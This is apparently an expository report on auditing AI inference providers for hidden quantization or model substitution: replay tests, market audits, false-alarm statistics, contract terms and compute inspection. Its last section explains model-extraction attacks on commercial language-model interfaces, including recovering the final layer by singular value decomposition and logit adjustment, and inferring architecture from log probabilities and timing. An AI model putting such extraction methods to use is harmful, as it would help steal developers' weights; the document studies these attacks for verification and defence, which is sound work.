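| 0.999 | 7.25 | 0.281 | 26 |
| 0.9999 | 30 | 0.375 | 80 |

Replaying the computation on the same GPU as the provider reduces the data needed for an AUC of 0.999 from 7.25 to 0.281 bytes per token. The benefit grows with the certainty required. The data needed for TOPLOC also falls, from 32 to 0.562 bytes.

With Qwen3-30B-A3B on the verifier's setup, an H200 running vLLM, 99.9% of honest tokens matched. On a single A100, only 97% matched, and the average margin was 0.02, the same as for an FP8 cache on an H200. An honest provider with A100s would therefore look, by raw average margin alone, like one that had secretly compressed its cache. The two smaller models were much less sensitive to the choice of GPU, with about 99% of honest tokens matching on either. The paper leaves open whether the mixture-of-experts design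 or the current software causes the difference.

A verifier who does not know the provider's GPU can pool honest runs from several setups and raise the threshold until all of them pass, but the higher threshold hides small changes. The temperature column in the earlier table comes from a pooled comparison, where the strict score did no better than chance even with 10,000 tokens. When both sides used H200s with the same software and layout, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the same temperature change reliably. Cross-entropy can detect it even in the pooled setting, because a higher temperature directly raises the share of unlikely tokens, so it's worth computing both scores.

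Pooling also requires deciding which setups count as honest. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the unquantized model under Hugging Face Transformers had an average margin of 0.06, slightly higher than the 0.05 for 4-bit weights under vLLM. Karvonen and colleagues considered this too large to accept as noise and left those runs out of their main pooled results. If they had included them, the FP8 cache would have become hard to detect. But with those runs excluded, a provider that honestly served the unquantized model with Transformers could be wrongly flagged.

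The reference must also match the promised number format. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* used Token-DiFR to look for sabotaged models that behave normally at full precision and maliciously once quantized. The test also flagged clean models openly running in 4 bits when the baseline was full precision, but with a 4-bit baseline it flagged every sabotaged model and no clean ones, though the three models tested were small. For the same reason, a customer promised FP8 should set the threshold using honest FP8 runs.

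If the provider discloses its whole serving configuration, the verifier may not have to tolerate any noise. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) repeated runs under unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers and got bit-identical results whenever the GPU model, software versions, number format, parallel layout and batch size were the same. The exceptions were some INT-quantized models whose kernels add partial sums in whatever order the chip finishes them. Number format affected the results most, followed by the attention kernel and then the GPU, which suggests matching them in that order.

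Under these conditions the check is pass or fail. The provider stores a hash of one late activation and reports the batch size, which adds one whole number per forward pass. The verifier recomputes the activation and compares hashes. If a provider misreports 0.1% of its records, checking 3,200 at random gives a 1 − 0.999^3200 ≈ 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

The verifier can replay the computation without the provider's GPU. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and imitates each rounding step of an A100, L40, L40S or H100. In a test on the attention layers of Qwen3-4B with 4,000 tokens of text, all 71 million intermediate values matched the GPU's. The emulator does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the largest models. Verifiers who prefer real hardware can keep a group of machines for each GPU architecture. *EigenAI* (2026)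 proposes this after finding identical hashes over 10,000 runs on two H100 machines but small differences between an A100 and an H100.

If the provider discloses nothing, the verifier could replay the same answers on several GPU types and keep the lowest score, which gives the provider the benefit of the doubt. The verifier would have to set the threshold using honest runs scored the same way. Identifying the GPU from text first is less promising because it is unreliable when the service samples tokens.

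### Testing live services at temperature zero

At temperature zero there is no noise term, so the margin is a gap between two logits and the verifier needs only the provider's text. Karvonen and colleagues used this method in November 2025 to test five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. They first ran the model locally in four versions (BF16, FP8 weights, FP8 cache and 4-bit weights) and replayed each version's answers through the BF16 copy to see what score to expect. They then sent the same 2,000 prompts to each company and scored about 500,000 tokens from each.

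| Provider | Score | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Groq | Between BF16 and FP8 cache | Fits the near-BF16 service it advertised |
| SiliconFlow | Near FP8 weights | Fits the FP8 it advertised |
| Hyperbolic | Higher | None identified |
| Cerebras | Higher | Older chat template and system prompt |
| DeepInfra | Higher | Older chat template and system prompt |

The results for Groq and SiliconFlow support what the companies advertised. The other three providers' high scores do not show that they used fewer bits than promised. Cerebras and DeepInfra put different text in front of the user's question, and the study did not measure how much of their scores this explained. Replaying their answers with the older template would have been a simple way to find out.

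Anyone can now run a similar check with *token-difr*, a free software package. It collects answers through OpenRouter and checks them using Fireworks, an inference company whose service returns the log probability of every token in a submitted text, so the user doesn't need a local copy of the model. An audit with 100 prompts and 200 tokens per answer, or about 20,000 tokens, typically costs less than two cents, and its match rate varies by only 0.1 percentage points between runs. Most providers have match rates above 95%.

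Even a precise match rate is hard to interpret. According to the package's documentation, serving FP8 instead of BF16 typically lowers the rate by 1 to 3 points. Converting the returned text back into tokens can also lower it by 1 to 3 points, since the same text can sometimes be split in more than one way. A different prompt format lowers it by 1 to 5 points, and a different system prompt by 5 to 20. A customer who sees 96% therefore can't tell from that figure alone whether the provider quantized the model.

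The reference may not be in full precision either. An example in the documentation lists Fireworks' own endpoint for a large Qwen model as FP8, so an honest BF16 provider of that model could lose a point or more. The documentation suggests checking Fireworks against the model developer's own service, or against saved answers from a local copy. The local copy is better for checking precision because the customer controls its number format.

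### Where replay is not possible

Replay needs the weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models. Song points out that a customer of such a service also lacks the full text the model processed, which may include a hidden system prompt and hidden reasoning, and the sampling seed. The provider could run the check itself or give an auditor access, but customers would have to trust the result. (Cryptographic proofs and hardware attestation are meant to remove this need for trust, and a later section weighs them.)

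For open models served at ordinary temperatures, the main obstacle is the seed, because the provider has to accept one with each request and disclose how its engine turns it into noise. vLLM does both, but services have no common standard, which is why *token-difr* works only at temperature zero. The customer should choose the seed, because a provider that reports one afterwards could try many and pick whichever best fits its tokens. Some engines instead sample by comparing a single random number with the running total of the probabilities, so the verifier has to measure how far that number lies from the range belonging to the claimed token.

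Speculative decoding makes replay harder. To save time, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. In the common version, a token can be an accepted proposal, a replacement for a rejected one, or an extra token added when the main model accepts every proposal. Each case uses different probabilities, so the provider would have to record which applied to each token, and the verifier would need the draft model too. Karvonen and colleagues describe such a check but did not test it. *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (2026) describes a newer design that could make this record-keeping easier. Its random draws for accepting or rejecting tokens depend only on the request's seed and the token's position, so another machine can reproduce them.

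Checks at temperature zero avoid the seed problem but cannot establish how the provider serves other requests. They will catch an honest mistake, such as a wrong template that affects every request. But a dishonest provider could run the full-precision model whenever a customer asks for temperature zero and a 4-bit copy the rest of the time. Special test prompts have the same weakness. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) examined five methods that rely on unusually sensitive queries, and all five lost their advantage over ordinary inputs once the provider filtered for such queries. Token-DiFR works on ordinary prompts, and with shared seeds a customer can check any logged request long after the provider has answered it. The provider would then have to serve every request as promised, because it could not know which ones the customer would later replay.

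## Deciding what a mismatch proves and holding a provider to account

A mismatch shows that an endpoint's answers differ from the reference by more than the test allows, but not why. The provider may have quantized the model to save money, but a software fault, a different prompt template, a new GPU or a mistake in the test can also cause a mismatch. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built a monitor that sends an endpoint 800 short requests at regular intervals and compares the answers with an earlier set. The monitor raised an alarm at the next reading when they changed a Qwen model from BF16 to INT8 on their own server, and also when they kept the model the same but replaced vLLM with Hugging Face Transformers.

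### Faults that look like a downgrade

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. In August 2025 users began to complain of worse answers, and the company took until September to find and fix the causes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes overlapping faults. A routing error sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts, and a change in load balancing later raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. A configuration error on TPU servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

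The remaining fault involved number formats. The model computed token probabilities in BF16, but the TPU compiler moved some operations to FP32. Parts of the program then gave different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes excluded from selection. Anthropic had used a workaround since December 2024. In August its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed another bug in the routine that finds the most probable tokens. The routine sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and models.

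An outsider who detected this mismatch might well have accused Anthropic of switching to a cheaper number format. But Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and part of the fix was to do more of the arithmetic in FP32. Customers can't check this by rerunning the model themselves because its weights are closed. Even the fix could have set off an alarm, since it slightly changes which tokens pass the sampling filter.

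Anthropic's own benchmarks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An outside test would probably have missed the routing error too at first. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, even a test that recognised every misrouted answer would need about ln(20)/0.008 ≈ 375 independent requests for a 95% chance of receiving one. The requests were not independent, because a customer who had reached the wrong server was likely to stay there. One customer could therefore accurately report constant trouble while another accurately reported none.

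### Settings and templates

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, publishes its weights and tests the companies that serve them. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests in which the model may call a tool, and checks whether the vendor's copy calls one in the same cases as Moonshot's own service. The score is

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the requests on which both call a tool, FP those on which only the vendor's copy does, and FN those on which only Moonshot's does. Two versions of the model gave these results in November 2025:

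| Model | Moonshot's service against itself, average | Lowest acceptable score | Vendors below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking | 76% | 73% | NovitaAI 72.2%, Chutes 68.1% |
| K2-0905 | 84% | 80% | Groq 69.5%, Nebius 50.6% |

Even a perfect copy would score only about 76% or 84%, because the model samples its answers. NovitaAI scored within four points of that, so its failure means little. The scores of Groq and Nebius are too low for chance to explain, but they don't show that either company used fewer bits.

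vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how low the score can fall without any change to the weights. An engineer ran K2-0905 on standard vLLM and got 248 tool calls, where Moonshot's service had made 1,286. Even if all 248 were in the right places, F1 could be at most 2 × 248 / (248 + 1,286) = 32%. The engine was leaving out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often carried on the conversation as plain text instead of answering. The engine also passed empty messages to the template in a form it could not handle, and it threw away valid calls whose identifiers had an unexpected format. After Moonshot corrected the template, the score rose to 83.6%, practically the same as the official service's agreement with itself.

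The verifier also measures how many tool calls follow the required format. On K2-0905, Moonshot's service scored 100%, the repaired vLLM copy 76%, and four commercial vendors 72 to 73%. According to vLLM, Moonshot's service has a component that stops the model from calling tools the request did not offer, and vLLM lacked it. The four vendors probably lacked it too, so a customer who attributed their scores to quantization would be mistaken.

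Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores for K2 Thinking to wrong sampling settings. The company's newer verifier therefore checks the settings before it runs any benchmark, then uses long competition problems to look for quantization damage and cache faults. The full evaluation takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so most customers will want to start with the settings.

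### Honest changes of hardware and load

In December 2025, the monitor built by Leshin and colleagues raised an alarm about the provider Parasail. When the researchers asked, Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that the company had moved to another hardware supplier. The researchers could not have learned this from the model's answers.

Frequent alarms don't necessarily mean poor service. In November 2025, nearly every reading of K2-0905 on DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while Moonshot's own service stayed stable. Yet DeepInfra passed Moonshot's verifier that month, and all 1,365 of its tool calls had the right format. A customer would have had reason to complain if they needed repeatable answers, but not if they only needed working tool calls.

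Traffic also adds variation. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tried to use language models as measuring instruments and found that the same request to the same model name could give a different reading later. They then ran a model on their own server with batch-invariant kernels, but this helped only while the server was quiet. Heavy traffic raised disagreement 8.4-fold, back to the level of the shared services. This is another reason to compare readings from the same hours of the day.

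### When the wrong model answers

Parikh's audit of October 2026 contains the clearest case against a provider. An endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick in FP8 gave one-word answers that matched Google's Gemma 4 31B, and Maverick ranked 91st among the 94 candidate models. The endpoint also named Gemma when Parikh asked which model it was. That is weak evidence by itself, but the billing supported it. OpenRouter billed three messages at 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, the same counts as for Gemma elsewhere, while the other Maverick providers billed 15, 40 and 21.

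The provider replied that it served Meta's official FP8 release, but it did not address the token counts. OpenRouter found Parikh's requests in its records and reproduced the counts. Five days later, OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint. This is about as strong as outside evidence gets, since a wrong template might explain the odd answers but would be unlikely to make every billed token count match Gemma's. It still doesn't prove intent, because loading the wrong model by accident would produce the same evidence.

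Three other endpoints in the audit failed to match their claimed model. One, sold as Kimi K2.5, answered like the older Kimi K2, but so did other providers' copies of K2.5 once Parikh turned their reasoning off. He therefore thinks the mismatch is probably due to a difference in settings. The other two cases remain unresolved, and one of them is a Mistral model on Mistral's own service.

Bills can reveal a substituted model but not a quantized one, because a 4-bit copy normally uses the same tokenizer as the original. For a suspected downgrade, the best equivalent is to test the rival explanations directly by running the model locally in 4 bits, in full precision with the older template, and in full precision on another GPU, then checking which copy the endpoint resembles most. An investigator who accuses a provider of a downgrade should show both that the endpoint differs from the BF16 reference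 and that it resembles the alleged downgrade.

| Explanation | What to expect | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate downgrade | Answers resemble a local copy in the cheaper format, and keep doing so after the settings match | The provider's deployment records; replay of ordinary requests with shared seeds |
| Fault | A sudden start; trouble on some servers, sessions or batch sizes | Tests from several accounts; incident logs; a fix that ends the mismatch |
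| Changed settings | Extra input tokens, a different reasoning mode or a different temperature | The same test with matching settings on both sides |
| Honest hardware or engine change | A lasting numerical shift with little change in benchmark scores | Replay on several GPUs and engines; a dated change record |
| Test error | No repeat with new prompts, or a reference that fails against itself | A fresh test and a comparison of two honest copies |

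Only the provider's records can show whether somebody chose the cheaper format or it was the default setting. A customer may not need to know, because if the contract promises BF16 and the service runs FP8, they did not get what they paid for in either case.

### How often an honest provider fails

Suppose a customer tests an honest endpoint every week with a false positive rate of 1%. The chance of at least one flag within a year is

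1 − 0.99^52 ≈ 41%.

A weekly test with a false positive rate of 5%, which many of the published tests use, has a 93% chance of wrongly flagging an endpoint at least once in a year. Even at a 1% rate, an auditor who tests 96 endpoints every week should expect about 50 false flags a year. One flag in a long series is therefore weak evidence, and an accusation that mentions only the flagged week would mislead readers.

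The simplest remedy is to retest after a flag, using new prompts and new reference answers, and count only a double failure. If false flags come from chance alone, an honest endpoint fails twice in a given week with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or about 0.5% over the year. Requiring two failures reduces power, since a test that catches a real downgrade 90% of the time catches it twice in a row only 81% of the time. If the downgrade lasts and both tests are repeated the next week, the chance of having caught it rises to 96%.

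Leshin and colleagues instead add up the evidence from all readings, using e-values. An e-value is a score that averages at most 1 for an honest endpoint. One way to get it from a test's p-value (the chance that an honest endpoint gives a result at least as extreme) is

e = 1 / (2√p).

A reading with p = 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, and one with p = 0.5 gives 0.71. The investigator multiplies the e-values as they arrive. If the readings are independent, the product for an honest endpoint has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, however long monitoring continues. A single reading at p = 0.01 doesn't justify an alarm, but three in a row give a product of 125, which does. However, Leshin and colleagues compare every reading with the same baseline, so an unusual baseline would distort all of them. Collecting a new baseline for each reading is safer if the customer can afford it.

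Repeating a test removes chance errors but not systematic ones. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed only the system prompts of five small models. Model equality testing rejected three of the five when the added prompt was a single space, and would presumably reject them again if repeated. *AgentProv* also reports that 44% of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter departed from the model's official template.

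In a rough example, suppose 50 of 1,000 endpoints secretly use fewer bits and a test catches 45 of them. If a sixth of the 950 honest endpoints add text to the prompt, and that text triggers the test two times in three, the test flags about 106 of them, plus another 8 honest endpoints by chance. About 70% of the flagged endpoints would then be honest. The share of downgraded endpoints is invented, but the other proportions are realistic. In Parikh's audit, 15 of 95 endpoints were identified as the right model but billed for more input than their peers, and two in three is the false-rejection rate of model equality testing mentioned earlier.

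### Fixing the rules in advance

An investigator who picks the threshold after seeing the results can make almost any test look good. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, Chen (2026) used billed token counts to judge whether two endpoints served models of the same family. The method made no mistakes on the 12 pairs used to set the threshold. Chen then kept that threshold fixed and tested 12 new pairs. Only six gave enough data to judge, and the method missed two of the four same-family pairs among those six.

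Chen's procedure is worth copying even though the method failed. It treats a blocked or incomplete measurement as "uninformative" instead of counting it as a mismatch. This made a difference, because 346 of the 2,160 calls on the new pairs returned an error or no token count. The following rules build on Chen's procedure and the cases above:

- Write down the test, the threshold, the number of requests, the schedule and the rule for repeats before the first test, and keep a dated hash of the document.
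- Compare two honest copies as a control. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin did this with two FP16 runs, at most 3% of answers looked like substitutions.
- Pin each request to one provider and turn off automatic fallbacks. Four of ten unpinned requests for Llama 4 Maverick in Parikh's audit carried the token counts of the endpoint that served Gemma.
- Save every request and answer with its time, settings, billed tokens and request number, including the tests that the provider passed.
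- Send the evidence to the provider before publishing it, and publish the reply.

Researchers disagree about whether to notify the provider before publishing. Bruckner gave no advance notice, arguing that his findings were not security flaws and that anyone could check the released data. Parikh wrote to the provider and the marketplace first. Notice lets a dishonest provider fix the endpoint and deny everything, but a saved record with request numbers largely guards against this. An honest provider may also have an explanation that no outside test could find.

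### What market-wide audits have found

The best-known early audit used model equality testing and flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints because their answers differed from those of Meta's released weights. Later audits covered other parts of the market. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer leading models at lower prices or in countries where the developer does not sell them.

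| Audit | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing, published 2025 | 31 Llama endpoints | 11 differed from the released weights |
| *Real Money, Fake Models*, March 2026 | 24 reseller endpoints | 11 failed identification; 3 more deviated substantially |
| Bruckner, July 2026 | 34 pairs of providers of the same model | 10 pairs differed unusually |
| Wang and colleagues, September 2026 | 9 OpenRouter endpoints for open models | 2, 7 or 8 flagged, depending on the test |
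| Parikh, October 2026 | 96 OpenRouter endpoints for open models | 4 did not match the claimed model |

These numbers don't show a falling trend, and none of them measures the share of providers that secretly quantize. The resellers had a much stronger incentive to cheat, and sometimes did so crudely. Wang and colleagues mention one case in which GLM-4-9B, a small open model, was served under the name GPT-5. Parikh's method is mostly insensitive to differences in precision, so its low count is weak evidence about quantization.

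The results for the nine endpoints depended heavily on the choice of test. Model equality testing flagged eight, the rank-based test seven, and Wang and colleagues' own test two. Their test looks at which of several equivalent tools a model picks, such as one of three calendar programs, and a hidden system prompt rarely changes that choice. Nobody outside the providers knows which verdicts were right. Bruckner's comparison also found a clear difference between GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure and on OpenAI's own service, where a customer would hardly expect a cheap substitute on either.

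### What providers disclose and what a contract can require

Providers tend to disclose the number format of a product, not of each answer. OpenRouter lists a format for many endpoints but not for others. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) used two open models through the provider Together, whose documentation gave their formats as FP8 and INT4, but the data returned with each answer did not record the format. A customer in that position can show what the provider advertised but not what ran on a particular day. The study then moved the models to a provider that documents BF16. Qwen's scores barely changed, while Llama's rose with one prompt and fell with another. Because the provider and the format changed together, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the higher precision.

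Some companies put the format in the product's name. In *Token Arena*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) accept names such as Turbo, Fast and FP8 as honest disclosure. That seems generous for Turbo and Fast, which don't specify how many bits the weights have.

Even an accurate label does not guarantee quality. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured six open models across competing providers and found that endpoints with the same label could differ sharply in accuracy. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.3-70B scored between 40% and 75% depending on the provider. Higher prices went with faster answers but had almost no correlation with accuracy (median 0.05). A customer who cares about results should therefore ask for a minimum score on their own tasks as well as a number format.

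A contract should specify the number format in terms that a test can check, such as "BF16 weights and a BF16 cache", rather than "full quality", which is impossible to test. It should mention the cache separately because an FP8 cache and FP8 weights produce almost the same replay scores, so a provider could otherwise blame a failed test on whichever one the contract left out. It should also name the exact model release, the template, any added system prompt and the default sampling settings, since these cause many false alarms.

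It is reasonable to require providers to give notice of changes and to put a configuration number on every answer. The number need not reveal the hardware, as long as it lets the provider look up later which setup produced the answer and lets the customer see when the setup changed. If Parasail's answers had carried such a number, its change of machines would have been clear without an investigation. Support for customer-chosen seeds would be even more valuable, because ordinary requests could then be checked by replaying them.

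The parties should also agree on the reference system, the threshold, the rule for repeats, and what happens after a confirmed failure. One workable arrangement would give the provider a fixed number of days to explain the failure with deployment records, which an independent auditor could examine in confidence. Without such a clause, the provider can respond to every mismatch by suggesting a new possible cause. A statistical test can't determine whether a proven mismatch is a breach of contract or misleading advertising, because that depends on what the provider promised and which law applies.

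### Checking claims about which chips did the work

The same traces could help an inspector check what a data centre claims to have computed, for example under an international agreement on AI. Cankaya's *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature* argues for this using experiments on dozens of inference setups. As in the bit-exact replay described earlier, a difference almost always pointed to a changed setup. The changes an inspector can detect depend on the hardware available for the rerun.

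| Where a rerun reveals the change | Changes |
|---|---|
| On identical or different hardware | The model, the input, the attention algorithm, the quantization method (even at the same number of bits) |
| On identical hardware | Batch size during generation, the splitting of layers across chips, a CUDA version with new kernel libraries |
| Nowhere | Batch size during prefill, several streams of work on one GPU, the number of stages in a pipeline of chips |

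An operator would declare which model, settings and chips it used, and the inspector would recompute a random sample of the operator's records, as in the pass-or-fail check on a provider. This would work on chips already in use. It could also expose some hidden work. If an operator declared a batch of 8 requests but had secretly added 8 of its own, the larger batch could change the rounding in the declared answers.

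The last row of the table shows a serious gap, though. Running several streams of work on one GPU doesn't change the results, so an operator could run a secret job on the same chip as a declared one without affecting the declared job's outputs. A correct record also can't rule out machines that the operator never mentioned. An inspector would need some other way to count the chips and measure how busy they are.

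A match also identifies a way of calculating, not a particular machine. Cankaya's emulator, for example, reproduces the arithmetic of several Nvidia GPUs on ordinary processors. Emulation may be too slow to fake a whole data centre's output, but an operator can get the same bits more cheaply by renting the right GPU elsewhere. An H100 rounds the same way as any other H100 running the same software, regardless of where it is, who owns it, whether it was smuggled, or whether an intruder controls the server. To connect a result to a particular machine, an inspector needs physical checks or a signed statement from the hardware.

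## Judging what the configuration gives a model thief

A model thief can study the same traces as an inspector. The thief may want to estimate a closed model's size and running cost, recover some of its weights through queries, run a copy that has already leaked, or smuggle the weights out of a data centre. Knowing the GPU and number format helps with the size estimate but helps little with the others.

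### Estimating size from speed

The speed of a service limits how large its model can be. To produce a token, a chip has to read every weight that the token needs, and its memory bandwidth caps how fast it can do so. An H100 reads at most 3.35 terabytes per second. If a single H100 produces 40 tokens a second for one user, the weights it reads for each token take up at most

3,350 / 40 ≈ 84 GB.

The number format determines how many parameters fit into 84 GB.

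| Number format | Bytes per weight | Most active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2 | 42 billion |
| FP8 | 1 | 84 billion |
| 4-bit | 0.5 | 168 billion |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token. A mixture-of-experts model can have ten times as many in total, and all of them have to fit in memory. A single H100 has 80 GB, which limits a model to about 40 billion total parameters at 16 bits each, 80 billion at 8 bits, or 160 billion at 4 bits.

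These are all upper limits. A small model on a badly tuned server could also produce 40 tokens a second, so the speed rules out large models but doesn't determine the model's size.

Batching makes the estimate less precise. Users in a batch share one reading of the weights, so sharing the chip doesn't raise the limit. But the chip also has to read every user's cache, which makes each step longer, so the model may be far smaller than the limit suggests. In a mixture-of-experts model, different users' tokens also need different experts, so the chip reads more parameters than are active for any one token. The estimate then falls between the active and total parameter counts.

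Using several GPUs raises the limit. If eight H100s each hold an eighth of every layer, they read their shares at the same time, and the limit rises from 84 to 670 GB. Speculative decoding also raises it, because the main model can check several proposed tokens each time it reads its weights. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, this often makes generation 1.5 to 2.5 times faster, which would put the single-GPU limit between 126 and 209 GB.

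If an outsider doesn't know the configuration, their estimate of the model's parameter count is uncertain by a factor of 4 for the number format, 8 for the number of GPUs and up to 2.5 for speculative decoding, or up to 80 altogether. Learning the format would reduce that to up to 20. That would help, but the estimate is only useful for closed models, because developers of open models publish the parameter count. As described earlier, nobody has shown that an outsider can identify a closed model's GPU from its answers, and the test for number format was unreliable on unfamiliar language models.

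Running costs are even harder to estimate because they depend on the batch size. Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour and generates 40 tokens a second for each user. With one user, it produces 144,000 tokens an hour, at about $14 per million. With 64 simultaneous users at the same speed per user, the cost falls to about 22 cents per million, so a rival who correctly identified the chip could still misjudge the cost per token by a factor of 64.

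### Recovering weights through queries

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used the public interface of two commercial OpenAI models, ada and babbage, to recover a small part of each, the last layer, for under $20. They had OpenAI's permission and deleted the data afterwards.

The attack relies on the shape of the last layer, which computes the logits as

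z = W · x.

Here x is the model's final internal state, a list of d numbers, and W is a matrix with one row of d weights for each token in the vocabulary. The model's width, d, is typically a few thousand, while the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more. Each list of logits has one entry per token, but every list is a weighted sum of the same d columns of W.

The attacker collects logits for more than d prompts, stacks them in a table and applies singular value decomposition, a standard method that splits the table into independent directions and measures the size of each. With exact arithmetic, d of the sizes would be above zero and the rest would be zero. Rounding makes the rest slightly larger than zero, so the attacker estimates d by finding where the sizes drop most sharply. On the open model Pythia-1.4B, the drop came almost exactly at the true width of 2,048. The same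 decomposition also gives a scrambled version of the layer, W · G, where G is an unknown d × d matrix.

Commercial services did not return full lists of logits, but some returned a few log probabilities and let customers raise or lower the score of chosen tokens. That was enough to reconstruct the rest. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, describe a version that needs only the top token's log probability. The attacker lowers another token's logit by 1 and sees the top token's log probability change from y to y′. The other token's original probability is then

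p = (exp(y − y′) − 1) / (1/e − 1).

For example, if the top token's probability rises from 50% to 53.4%, the other token had a probability of 10%.

Rounding can hide small probabilities from this method. BF16 values between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart, so if a service returned log probabilities in BF16, lowering a token with a probability well below 1% would usually cause no visible change.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Carlini and colleagues recovered only the width, for under $200, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Ellis and colleagues report that by 2026 most commercial providers revealed at most the log probability of the token produced and no longer let customers adjust logits. Where a service still allows adjustments, Chen and Gong's method can recover exact logits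 from text, so Carlini and colleagues' attack may still work.

Even a successful attack yields little of the model. The last layer of LLaMA 7B has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or 131 million, about 2% of the total. A thief cannot run the model with only that layer, which is still scrambled by G.

When Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on open models, lower precision did not make the recovered layer less accurate. The typical error per weight was 0.0004 to 0.0006 for two FP32 models and 0.00003 to 0.00008 for four FP16 models. Random weights would have been off by about 0.02. The models also differed in other ways, so these results do not show that FP16 helps the attacker.

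Knowing the number format wouldn't let a thief correct the stolen weights by rounding, because the stolen values are scrambled. The researchers calculated the error of 0.00005 after using the real weights, which a thief doesn't have, to undo the scrambling. Even then, rounding would help only if the format were coarse enough. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 values are 0.00012 apart, so the error would be less than half a step and rounding could recover many weights exactly. FP16 values are about 0.000015 apart, which makes the same error roughly three steps. Knowing the format would also let an attacker estimate the rounding noise, but the drop in the singular values already shows roughly how much to expect.

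The queries also reveal only the version of the model that the endpoint runs, so if the provider has quantized the last layer, the thief gets the quantized weights. A thief who mainly wants the model's abilities would do better to train another model on that model's answers, which requires no knowledge of the GPU or number format.

### Inferring the architecture through restricted interfaces

Ellis and colleagues developed NightVision, a method that estimates a model's width from the log probability of each token the service produces. Since the attacker can't choose which token's log probability to see, the method samples the same prompts repeatedly until the same tokens have appeared under most of them. Each prompt is five random characters from sources such as Arabic, Braille and emoji, so that no token is much more likely than the rest.

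The resulting table is incomplete, and BF16 rounding adds noise to it. The sizes fall gradually, without the sharp drop that Carlini and colleagues saw, so the method has to estimate where the signal ends. Across 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, the estimated width was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models.

To estimate the depth, or number of layers, NightVision sends long prompts and measures the time until the first token. For a prompt of ℓ tokens, a model with L layers and width d takes roughly

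time ≈ β · L · ℓ² · d + α,

where timings of known models supply α and β. With a vocabulary of V tokens and the paper's default proportions, the number of parameters is then about

P ≈ 2Vd + 13Ld².

For Llama-3.1-8B, with V = 128,256, d = 4,096 and L = 32, the formula gives 8.03 billion parameters, which is correct. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts, it gives only 3.2 billion even with the true width and depth. That is close to the model's 3.4 billion active parameters but about a tenth of its 30.5 billion total, because the formula assumes that the model uses every weight for every token. Many of the largest models are also mixtures of experts, so a thief could badly underestimate their size.

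The paper's main error figure for depth and parameter count, about 53% on models with at least 3 billion parameters, applies when the attacker already knows the width. When the width had to be estimated, the average error in the parameter count was about 65%. The method typically needs about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens. The timings came from servers handling one request at a time, whereas a public service adds queues and network delays.

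Knowing the GPU hardly improved these estimates. Ellis and colleagues timed the known models on an H200 and the target on an A100, then swapped the machines. After they corrected for the difference in speed, the average error was about 50%, as it was when the known models and the target ran on the same GPU. The correction requires timings of other models on the target's hardware, but not the name of its GPU.

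Newer closed models often return no log probabilities, which rules out NightVision's width estimate. Incompressible Knowledge Probes, a 2026 method by Bojie Li that Ellis and colleagues describe, needs only text. It estimates the parameter count from how many obscure factual questions the model answers correctly, since a larger model can memorise more facts. This estimate doesn't use any information about the GPU or number format.

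### Running a stolen copy

A thief who already has the weights gains little from knowing how the provider served them. The files show the number format, and the model will run on other hardware with enough memory, with only the usual rounding differences in its output. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) mentions a leak of Meta's Llama weights. Meta had been sharing the weights with users who accepted its terms, so nobody needed to infer anything about its servers. The extraction of the last layers of OpenAI's models did not depend on the GPU or number format either. These are only two cases, and victims have little reason to publish the details, so other thieves may have used such information.

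Hardware locking is meant to make stolen weights useless on the wrong machine. In a hard lock, the owner measures a fingerprint of the authorised machine, turns it into an encryption key and stores the model only in encrypted form. Each time the machine loads the model, it measures its fingerprint again to decrypt the weights. A different machine's fingerprint produces the wrong key, and the model does no better than random guessing. Clifford and colleagues propose three kinds of fingerprint.

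| Fingerprint | What the machine measures | Which machines share it | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Clock cycles needed for repeated additions | Some cards with the same chip design | At most about a million |
| Numerical | Rounding errors in a series of layers | GPUs of one model with the same software version | Unknown, probably few |
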